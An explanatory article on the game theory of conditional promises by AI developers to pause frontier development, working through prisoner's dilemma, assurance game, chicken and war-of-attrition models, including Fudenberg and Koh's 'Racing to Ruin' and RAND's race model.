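# Game theory of conditional promises to pause AI development

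## The game theory needed to read a promise to pause

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have said they would slow down or stop if their competitors did the same. A conditional pause commitment is a developer's promise, dependent on what its rivals do, to slow or stop work on more capable models. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides ways to work out when such a promise should be believed.

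A much-quoted example comes from Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he answered. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed at least on some minimum standards. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* prints his reply at length.

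Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discussed the subject with Hassabis at another session. Amodei expected AI to surpass people at everything within a year or two, and Hassabis expected this in five to ten years. Amodei said he would prefer the longer wait. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him that he could just slow down. He replied that geopolitical adversaries, by which he meant China, were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. If the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

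Later accounts tend to merge the two sessions. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), retells them as one exchange, which makes the remark about enforcement seem to be about rival companies. Amodei's doubt was about states, and he was optimistic about a bargain between companies.

Neither man promised anything, and campaigners have tried to get them to. Stop The AI Race, a protest group, demands that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development (work on the most advanced models) if every other lab does so. Under that wording, any one lab could block the pause by refusing to join. Anthropic took a more guarded position in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that the company would slow down only if the other leading labs did too and there were some way to verify it. Fortune (2026) quotes a further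 requirement that the labs be well-resourced and in "multiple countries". Anthropic's version doesn't require every lab to join, but it leaves open how many are enough and who decides that they have stopped.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has players, strategies and payoffs. The players here are AI developers. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation it may meet. In the simplest games, each player makes a single choice, either to race (develop at full speed) or to pause (stop capability work). These games leave out pacing, the middle option of advancing no faster than safety work allows. Payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. They reflect everything the player cares about, so a developer whose leaders fear a catastrophe has different payoffs from one whose leaders do not, even if both sell the same product to the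 same customers.

Two developers with two choices each can produce four outcomes. Four letters stand for what a developer gets in each:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | R | S |
| **Developer races** | T | P |

The letters abbreviate reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment, names that come from the literature on the prisoner's dilemma.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. To find one, we hold the rival's choice fixed and look for the better reply. The developer compares R with T if the rival pauses, and S with P if the rival races. An equilibrium is stable, but it may still be bad for every player.

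### Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game and chicken

In the prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. In the usual story, two partners in crime are under arrest, and each can betray the other or stay silent. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the thought experiment to work at RAND, the American research organisation, in the 1950s. If the four payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, racing earns a developer 4 instead of 3 when its rival pauses, and 2 instead of 1 when its rival races. Each developer therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 by pausing. A promise to pause is worthless here unless something outside the game changes the payoffs, because the developer that made it does better by breaking it even if the rival pauses.

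The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, requires only R > T and P > S. The second name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each developer prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If neither developer chooses at random, the game has two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race. Both developers may prefer the first and still be stuck in the second. A developer that promises to pause if its rival does will want to keep the promise, so the difficulty is convincing the rival of that.

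Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each developer most wants to race while the other pauses, but the worst result for either is that both race (T > R > S > P). If neither developer randomizes, in equilibrium one races and the other pauses. A promise to pause therefore gives the rival a reason to race, and a developer gains more by convincing the rival that it will never stop.

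In all three games, each side chooses only once. In a war of attrition, which Fudenberg and Koh trace to the biologist John Maynard Smith's 1974 work, each side loses something for as long as it continues and gains if the other stops first. Two developers that both want the race to end can therefore keep going for a long time, each waiting for the other to stop.

### The rival developers and what each fears

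The American companies at or near the front are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese developers are behind them but closing the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies signed in July, describes every company and every country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. For Anthropic the pressure is partly financial. Amodei said at Davos that its revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025, and he linked that growth to the capability of its models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large share offerings, although OpenAI had postponed its own beyond the end of the year. Google has the money to wait, but it had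 only just recovered from a period when observers thought DeepMind was lagging behind OpenAI. Meta's technology chief had called its Llama 4 model a disappointment, so Meta would be pausing while behind. All the American companies also face the worry, shared by the White House, that a pause on their side would give China the lead.

Another fear is that a developer could not regain lost ground. Nonzero cites a 2023 investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A developer that believes this about its rivals will assign S a very low value.

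These fears support the ranking P > S, meaning that if the others are going to race, it is better to race too. That ranking holds in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, and it counts against chicken, at least as the companies see their own position. It leaves open whether T is above R, and commentators differ on this without always noticing. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the same label because everyone may be safer slowing together, while a lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both descriptions fit an assurance game just as well. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that a lab would keep racing even if it knew that all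 the others had stopped.

Researchers also disagree about which game describes the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They reason that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, then the race threatens their survival through war between great powers or loss of control over the system.

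Chang asked Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if his rivals paused, which is a good test of whether he ranks R above T. Taken at face value, his answer, "I think so", means that he does. But Nonzero points out that this was easy to say when nobody expected the other players to agree any time soon. Amodei's wish for a longer timeline is weaker evidence, since someone in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers that everybody slow down.

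### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. An interview answer about a hypothetical pause comes close, apart from some risk to the speaker's reputation. In an assurance game such talk can still do some good. Suppose a developer thinks that its rival will pause with probability p, and must choose before it can see what the rival does. Pausing is the better bet when

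p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The numerator is the loss from pausing against a racer, and R − T is the gain from matching a rival that pauses. Once the developer has to weigh probabilities, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the developer should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. If S falls to −7, as it might for a company that thought falling behind would destroy it, the threshold rises to 90%. A statement from the rival that moves p across the threshold changes the outcome without changing anyone's payoffs. The statement then helps to make itself true, because a rival that has persuaded the developer to pause now wants to pause as well.

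In a prisoner's dilemma played once, no value of p makes pausing the better choice. Even a developer that fully believes its rival's promise does better by racing and collecting T. The rival knows this and would break its promise anyway, so the theory predicts that both will race despite the promise. That prediction depends on the payoffs being right. A person who hates breaking his word has a lower T than the business calculation alone suggests, and may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

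In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann identified a weakness in the case for talk in the assurance game. If T is greater than P, a speaker who secretly plans to race also wants the listener to pause. Honest and dishonest speakers then have the same reason to say "we will pause", so a careful listener learns nothing from hearing it. T is very probably greater than P for AI companies, since a developer that is racing would surely prefer its competitors to pause. So even if the race is an assurance game, friendly statements are weaker evidence than they seem. They may still help two developers who already partly trust each other to settle on the same plan.

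### Promises, threats and commitments

A promise is a statement that the speaker will do something that would help the listener, and a threat is a statement that the speaker will do something that would hurt them. Either is credible if the speaker will want to carry it out when the time comes. "We will pause if you pause, and race if you race" combines a promise and a threat. The promise is credible when the speaker prefers pausing together to racing while the rival pauses (R > T). The threat is credible when the speaker prefers racing together to pausing while the rival races (P > S). Both are credible in an assurance game, only the threat is credible in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither is credible in chicken.

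A commitment, in the strict sense, is a step that changes the speaker's own later options or payoffs so that the announced act becomes its best or only option. One example is a contract with a heavy penalty for resuming work. The economist Thomas Schelling catalogued many such devices. If one developer in a prisoner's dilemma could bind itself to copy whatever its rival did, the rival could no longer get T, because racing would bring racing in return. The rival would have to choose between R and P, so it would pause to get R. A binding conditional promise can therefore lead both developers to pause where the same promise, if it were not binding, would achieve nothing.

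A conditional promise to pause depends on two things besides sincerity. First, the developer making it must be able to see whether its rival has stopped, and soon enough to respond, which is why Anthropic asked for verifiable conditions. Second, someone or something must hold the developer to its promise. Amodei's word "enforceable" refers to this second requirement, which he thought would be very hard to meet between the United States and China. A company acting alone can write the condition into its own safety policy, but it can usually rewrite the policy too.

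By this standard, most of what are called conditional pause commitments are only promises, and some are less than that. Michael Trazzi, the organiser of Stop The AI Race, complains that a chief executive who says what he "expects" his company to do has not committed it to anything. Hassabis said that he would probably advocate a pause, which describes his own preferences and leaves open what Google would do.

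## Racing or pausing as a two-by-two game

Whether a developer would stop if its rivals stopped depends on which is larger, T or R. Several researchers have tried to work this out by building the four payoffs from simpler parts, such as the value of coming first, the value of coming second, and the probability and severity of a catastrophe.

Three of these models seem to contradict one another. Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, call the race a prisoner's dilemma. Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, disagrees in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest, under some conditions even if its rival races. An example with made-up numbers helps explain the disagreement.

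### A worked example

Two developers are competing to build a very powerful AI system. Coming first is worth 100 to a developer and coming second is worth 10. If both pause, each gets 60. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both of them, and it happens with probability p if anyone races. A developer that races against a pauser always comes first. Two racers win equally often, so each can expect 55 if nothing goes wrong (half of 100 plus half of 10). The payoffs are

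T = 100(1 − p), R = 60, P = 55(1 − p), S = 10(1 − p).

P is greater than S for every p below 1, because once the rival is racing, the danger exists anyway, and a developer that pauses gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. R is always greater than P. Only the order of T and R changes with p. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 0.4, where T is greater than R, and an assurance game when p is above 0.4, where R is greater than T.

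Valuing catastrophe at 0 makes it only 10 points worse than coming second, which is odd if the catastrophe is human extinction. If catastrophe is valued at −100 instead, T becomes 100 − 200p and the switch comes at p = 0.2.

The example also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If one racer instead brings a risk of 0.3 and two bring a risk of 0.9, with catastrophe still worth 0, then P falls below S and the game becomes chicken.

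| Risk with one racer | Risk with two racers | Value of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 38.5 | 7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 27.5 | 5 | Assurance game |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −100 | 40 | 60 | 8.5 | −23 | Assurance game |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 5.5 | 7 | Chicken |

A lone racer brings the same risk of 0.3 in three of the four rows, yet those rows are three different games.

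### When holding back is only a slower race

In the RAND model, two countries, such as the United States and China, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The baseline is closer to pacing than to pausing, because the model assumes that one of the two countries will build AGI.

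The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. A baseline country facing an accelerating one wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives. This cost stands for misuse, loss of control or a conflict between great powers. Treating acceleration as racing and the baseline as pausing, the payoffs are

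T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
R = (A + B)/2
P = (A + B)/2 − c
S = xA + (1 − x)B − c.

Subtracting R from T leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is its extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between first and second place. If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both countries to accelerate. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game, and both holding back is also an equilibrium.

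With A = 100, B = 10 and x = 0.2, the gain from speeding up is 27. A cost of 20 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 40 makes it an assurance game. The value of second place matters a lot because one country finishes second even when both hold back. If B rises to 60, perhaps because the winner's technology spreads quickly, the gain falls to 12, and a cost of 20 is then enough to make mutual restraint stable.

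So the model allows both games, despite the RAND report's title. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate A, B, x or c. They write that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both believe the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, and that their incentives could favour cooperation if both came to believe the opposite. The title reflects a view of what the two governments currently believe.

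A second version of the model has many rounds. In each round there is a probability q that AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect returns from the AI they have so far. Suppose that a country accelerating alone earns d more per round than it would if both held back. If each country must keep the same strategy throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B) + d × q/(1 − q).

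The last factor, q/(1 − q), is the average number of rounds before the one in which AGI arrives, which is nine if q = 0.9. With d = 1 and the original numbers, c must then exceed 36 instead of 27. Money earned before AGI arrives makes restraint harder, which fits what Amodei said about Anthropic's revenue.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that can respond to each other. Both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If mutual acceleration brings the same returns per round as mutual restraint, a cost of just 3.6 is enough to make restraint stable. But this threat works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

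### When a pause leaves nobody second

In Papenhausen's model the two sides can be countries or companies, and each either builds superintelligence or does not. If neither builds it, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that wins the race and keeps control of its system gets W, and the loser gets −W. Two racers have equal chances of winning. With probability p the winner loses control of its system, and then both sides get D, a large negative number. The model assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system matters. Writing |D| for the size of the loss, the payoffs are

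T = (1 − p)W − p|D|
R = 0
P = −p|D|
S = −(1 − p)W − p|D|.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if p is less than W/(W + |D|) and an assurance game if p is greater. That threshold is 50% when catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% when it is nine times as bad, and 1% when it is 99 times as bad.

Papenhausen was replying partly to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That is correct only if doom is no worse than victory is good. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of doom at 10% or more. If they also think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they should want to pause when they are sure their rivals will too.

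But they may not weigh the two that way. One commenter on the post pointed out that fast progress could let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A chief executive who thinks like this might value winning as much as he fears doom. The switch would then be back at a risk of 50%, so at 10% he would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The loser's payoff does not appear in the formula for the switch, because nobody comes second if both sides pause, and a side that races against a pauser comes first. So the fear of losing, however strong, cannot turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing is, the more a side must trust its rival before pausing makes sense. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and p is 20%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely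 to pause. That threshold rises to 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good.

The model also assumes that both sides prefer a joint pause to a joint race, because it sets the loser's payoff at −W, so that even a race with no risk brings the two sides nothing on average. If AI would benefit even the loser and the risk is very low, both may prefer racing together, and the order becomes T > P > R > S, a game called deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind for each round (2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6). Two players who always play safe do better than two who never do only when the cumulative risk over the race passes about 13%. Below that level, neither would have any reason to ask the other for a promise to pause. Someone who thinks that AI is safe and good for almost everyone sees the real race as a deadlock.

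### Whether the loser's system is dangerous too

Papenhausen acknowledged in the comments that the results change if the losing side's AI can also cause a catastrophe. Pausing then becomes the only equilibrium at high levels of risk, because a developer that joins a race adds a second dangerous system to the first.

In the worked example, suppose each racer's system has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance of surviving two racers is (1 − p)², so P becomes 55(1 − p)². The game still stops being a prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.4. Above p = 0.82, though, a developer does better to pause even if its rival races, so it doesn't need a promise from its rival. If catastrophe has a payoff of −100, that threshold drops to 0.29.

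The idea that the game changes with the level of risk is older than these models. In 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* described a game in which a side loses 1 by building, a lone builder takes 10 from its rival, and each side loses 10 in a catastrophe. If any building brings a 50% chance of catastrophe, a lone builder loses 1 on average, so each side wants to do whatever the other does. Working through those payoffs gives a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and an assurance game from 45% to 90%. Above 90%, not building is best whatever the other side does, because the prize is too unlikely to make up for the 1 lost by building.

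### When pausing alone lowers the risk

Roussel and colleagues also find that a country may do best to pause while its rival races, but for a different reason. In their game, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. If the superintelligence is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). If it is uncontrolled, both states lose C.

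A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a paused state that wins has no such risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers. The chance of winning depends on which state has more capability, whether each is racing, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

When two states are equally capable, uncertainty is low, and the loser gets nothing, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for C, the harm of losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win. Mutual pausing is an equilibrium when C is above about 1.6. Pausing is each state's best choice, whatever its rival does, when C is above about 8.9. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the first threshold and an assurance game between the two.

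The value of second place matters in this model, as it does in RAND's. If second place is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also lowers the thresholds, because speed then gives a racer less of an advantage. If second place is worth nothing, doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The second threshold depends on the model's definition of a pause, under which a paused state can still win. At parity it beats a racing rival about 18% of the time, and the superintelligence is then perfectly safe. Pausing alone therefore cuts the total risk from 15% to about 12.3%. When C is large enough, that 2.7-point reduction is worth more to the state than the victories it gives up.

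If a paused state built nothing and the racing state always succeeded, the risk would stay at 15%, and pausing alone would never be the better choice, however high C was. The assumption that a paused state can still build superintelligence also makes a mutual pause more attractive, because each of two equal states still has an even chance of winning safely. So the argument applies to a pause during which safety work leads to a safe superintelligence, but much less to a permanent ban.

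The model also covers states with unequal capabilities. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states did the same thing, and C is 2. The leader then does better to pause whatever the other state does, because it will probably win anyway and would like to win safely. The trailing state does better to race, which raises its chance of winning from about 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. It is a problem for a leading developer's conditional promise, because the leader may say it will resume racing if its rival does not stop, but the rival can work out that the leader would rather stay paused.

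In a blog post about *The Selfish Moratorium*, a paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the team stressed that a nuclear warhead mainly harms the enemy, while a superintelligence that nobody controls also endangers its developer. They added that the model does not predict a pause, and that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they risk. They concluded only that critics are wrong to assume a moratorium must go against a country's interests.

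### When a second racer adds a lot of risk

Chicken hardly features in these models. Abraham and colleagues mention it in an appendix and dismiss it as unrealistic. It cannot occur in their main model because the cost, c, is positive and stays the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They list this as a limitation. If the cost is instead 20 when one country accelerates and 50 when both do, the payoffs (with A = 100, B = 10 and x = 0.2) become T = 62, R = 55, S = 8 and P = 5, and the game is chicken.

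In the worked example, a second racer must be extremely dangerous to turn the game into chicken. If catastrophe has a payoff of 0 and one racer creates a risk of 0.3, the risk from two has to exceed 0.87. Two independent risks of 0.3 combine to only 0.51, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The second racer would have to make the first much more reckless, for example by leaving it no time for safety tests. Chicken is more plausible if catastrophe has a payoff of −100. In that case, if one racer creates a risk of 0.15, the risk from two needs to be only 0.40.

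### What a single choice leaves out

In a two-by-two game, each developer chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Real developers release new models every few months and change their plans when a rival does something unexpected. Fudenberg and Koh criticize an earlier static model on these grounds, because questions of observation and of coordination over time cannot arise in it. A two-by-two game cannot show two companies each waiting for the other to stop first, or how long a developer would take to notice that its rival had started again.

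The three models also assume that both sides estimate the risk equally, although real developers disagree about it, and they include only two players and two choices. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A newer RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), allows sabotage. In its simplest game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although risks that build up over time could make them willing to cooperate.

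The speed of AI development does not prove that the incentives leave developers no choice, though people often cite it as proof. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether there is treasure or soldiers inside, and argues that hauling is not wise just because every city is doing it. The simple models are consistent with her argument, since both sides racing is an equilibrium in the assurance game as well as in the prisoner's dilemma.

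The models also show which beliefs would make a developer's promise to pause worthless. In Papenhausen's model, a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% would keep racing alone only if it thought catastrophe was less than nine times as bad as winning is good.

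## "Racing to Ruin": two companies each waiting for the other to stop first

Two AI companies are in a war of attrition if racing hurts both but the last to stop keeps a lead. Economists have used the same game to study price wars, according to *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988).

### The classic contest

Suppose that a company gains V by outlasting its rival and loses c for each month it holds out. In the symmetric equilibrium, each company quits at random, at a rate of c/V. With V = 10 and c = 1, that is 10% a month. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) derives this rate from the condition that a player gains nothing by quitting earlier or later. Here, a company that waits another month loses 1 but has a 10% chance of winning 10, so the expected gain equals the loss. It would hold out for certain if its rival were more likely to quit, and quit at once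 if its rival were less likely to.

If each side gives in at a rate of 10% a month, the contest lasts five months on average. Each side loses 5 on average by waiting and has an even chance of winning 10, so neither gains anything on average. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) credit this result to Maynard Smith's 1974 analysis.

In other equilibria, one side quits immediately and the other never would. These waste nothing, but the theory does not determine which side quits. Nalebuff and Riley found that when each player knows only its own stakes, a range of equilibria exists in which one side is aggressive and the other passive. A visible difference between the players can decide who backs down, even if it has no effect on the payoffs.

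If there is a small chance that a player will never quit, the game has only one equilibrium. In Levin's version, with V = 10 and c = 1, if each side thinks the other is 5% likely to be such a player, every ordinary player has quit after 30 months. If one side is 5% likely to be stubborn and the other only 1%, the side with the 1% chance has an 80% chance of quitting immediately. A reputation for never giving in is therefore valuable in the classic contest.

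### A race that endangers both companies

In the classic contest, a player that quits suffers no further losses. Fudenberg and Koh changed this in *Racing to Ruin*, first released in July 2026. In their model, a company that stops alone remains in danger because its rival can still cause a disaster that ruins them both.

The two companies are identical. Each advances its technology at the same constant speed until it stops, and it can never restart. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either company is still developing, a disaster may happen that permanently ends both companies' profits. The risk at any moment depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built. Fudenberg and Koh describe the risk as if some higher level of technology, unknown to both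 companies, would trigger the disaster.

Consider a company whose rival has just stopped at the same level. Continuing for a short time increases all its future profits by some proportion, but it may also lose all of them. If another month would add 3% to its future profits and carry a 2% risk of disaster, it should continue. If the risk were 4%, it should stop. Writing g(t) for the proportional gain per unit of time at technology level t, and λ(t) for the hazard, the threshold is the first level at which

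g(t) ≤ λ(t).

Here g(t) measures the gain assuming the rival's technology does not advance. In a real race the rival advances too and takes back some of the profit. The threshold is therefore the point where a company would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop.

If both companies can see each other perfectly, neither goes past this threshold in any equilibrium. Suppose both have reached it. If one stops, the other sees this at once and stops too, because the hazard of continuing now outweighs the gain even against a rival that is standing still. The first company can therefore end the race by stopping. If it continued, the extra profit would not be worth the hazard even in the best case, where its rival stands still.

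There is also a lower limit, the level at which a company would stop if its rival had made no progress. In every equilibrium, the leader ends up between the two limits.

### A worked contest

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each company earns a share of a market. If its own technology is x and its rival's is y, its profit is proportional to

e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first factor is the value of the market to that company, which grows with its own technology at rate β. The fraction is its market share, and γ measures how strongly a lead shifts customers. For two companies at the same level, the proportional gain from advancing is β + γ/2. The hazard, λ₀e^(κt), starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ.

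With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the gain is 0.8. The threshold solves 0.2e^(0.4t) = 0.8, so t = 2.5 × ln 4, or about 3.47. The lower limit is about 1.91. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh computed for this case, both companies continue until 3.47 and stop together.

Perfect observation eventually stops the race, but a disaster has probably happened by then. The hazard accumulated up to t = 3.47 is 1.5, so the chance of a disaster by that time is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. If the two companies could sign a binding contract to stop on the same day, they would choose a much earlier one. Neither gains market share when both advance, so the only gain from continuing together is the 0.3 from market growth. They would therefore stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, at t = 1.01, when the chance of a disaster so far is 22%.

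With the same numbers, the race can pass from one two-by-two game to another. Suppose each company chooses between stopping now and racing for a short time longer. The payoffs per unit of time, measured relative to both stopping and as a proportion of future profits, are T = 0.8 − λ, R = 0, P = 0.3 − λ and S = −0.5 − λ.

| Technology level | Hazard | Game | Chance of disaster by the end of the stage |
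|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.01 | 0.2 to 0.3 | Deadlock | 22% |
| 1.01 to 3.47 | 0.3 to 0.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | 78% |
| Above 3.47 | Above 0.8 | Assurance game | Approaches 100% if the race never stops |

A company's promise to pause if its rival does is credible only in the last stage. Between 1.01 and 3.47, both companies would like a joint pause, but each would break it.

This result assumes that companies care only about profit. If a company's leaders think a disaster is twice as bad as losing all future profits, they will want to match a rival's pause once the hazard reaches 0.4. That happens at a level of 1.73, when the cumulative chance of a disaster is 39%. Their promise to pause therefore becomes credible sooner than it would if they cared only about profit.

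### When news of a stop arrives late

In the model so far, each company learns immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag of random length. News that a rival has stopped is always correct, but until it arrives, a company can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped undetected.

A company that stops first now loses profits while it waits, because its rival is still advancing, and the disaster can still happen. If the lag is long enough, each company does better to keep racing. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, and a disaster is certain in the end.

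To calculate how long is too long, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler example in which the hazard is constant. A company's own progress raises its profit at rate a, its rival's progress lowers it at rate b, the hazard is h, and the company discounts the future at rate r. They assume that h is greater than a, which means that the companies are already past the threshold and each wants to stop if the other does. Endless racing is an equilibrium when the average lag is at least

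(h − a + b) / (r × a).

With a = 0.5, b = 0.25, h = 1 and r = 0.1, the critical lag is 15 units of time. That is surprisingly long, since with a hazard of 1 the disaster comes after one unit on average. At that lag, a company that stops has only about a 6% chance that its rival will hear before the disaster, but it is still just willing to stop because surviving is worth so much more than racing. At a hazard barely above 0.5, the critical lag falls to 5 units. Companies need faster news when the danger is less extreme because racing on is then a better alternative.

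In the endless race, each company's strategy is to continue until it learns that the other has stopped, and then to stop at once. This is a sincere conditional promise that both companies would keep, but neither ever has to, because neither stops first. Hassabis's answer at Davos fits both this kind of race and a joint stop. Stopping together is also an equilibrium in this example, whatever the lag, as long as each company is sure that the other is rational.

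When the lag is shorter than the critical value, every equilibrium in the example ends with both companies stopping. But each company would rather stop second, because the second to stop keeps advancing until it learns that its rival has stopped, and so ends with better technology. This creates a war of attrition in which the prize is the lead a company can build during the lag.

This contest is short when detection is fast, as the formula c/V shows. In the example, delay by both companies costs each about 7.5 times its current profit per unit of time. The prize for stopping second is about that amount multiplied by the average lag. Halving the lag halves the prize but leaves the cost of delay unchanged, so the companies give in about twice as quickly. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, if detection is fast enough and profits and risks meet a certain condition late in the race,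 the leader's average overshoot past the threshold is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

### Doubt about whether the rival will ever stop

Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company might be a "crazy type" that never stops. A company could behave this way because it was sure its technology was safe, so a "crazy type" need not be irrational.

Suppose the average lag is 2 units, with the other numbers as before. The possible outcomes are worth the following, in multiples of a company's current profit per unit of time.

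| What happens | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Both companies stop now | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the company races until it hears | 5.45 |
| The company stops first, and the rival stops when it hears | 3.24 |
| Both race until the disaster | 1.18 |
| The company stops, and the rival never does | 0.74 |

Rational companies can stop in two ways. They can stop together on an expected date, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow.

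If both companies are due to stop on the same date, each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof leaves a company 4.55 worse off if its rival is rational (10 − 5.45) and 0.44 better off if its rival is crazy (1.18 − 0.74). Stopping on the date is therefore worthwhile if the company thinks its rival is at least 9% likely to be rational. Stopping first requires a probability of at least 17%, because it gains only 2.07 over endless racing if the rival is rational and loses the same 0.44 if not.

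When each company thinks the other is less than 9% likely to be rational, every equilibrium is a race to ruin, even if both are rational. Between 9% and 17%, rational companies may stop together immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17%, no equilibrium makes racing forever certain, because a company that expected it would do better to stop first. Two rational companies may still fail to stop, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust increases, and is at most about 4% when each thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational.

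A little trust is not always enough. The percentages are low because a hazard of 1 makes racing almost suicidal, so a company has little to lose by trusting its rival. With a hazard of 0.55 and everything else unchanged, every equilibrium is a race to ruin unless the probability is at least 44%. Trust also has to be justified, because if the rival really is crazy, one company's pause makes the disaster no less certain.

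In the classic war of attrition, a reputation for never quitting helps a player win. In this race, it hurts the company that has it, because it removes the rival's reason to stop. A company gains by convincing its rival that it would stop, for example through an act that a company determined to race would find too expensive.

### How faster news can make things worse

If news that a company has stopped travels faster, stopping first becomes more attractive because the rival follows sooner. But each company also loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, which undermines a plan to stop together. Fudenberg and Koh show that at some levels of trust, speeding up the news does harm at first and helps only when the news becomes faster still.

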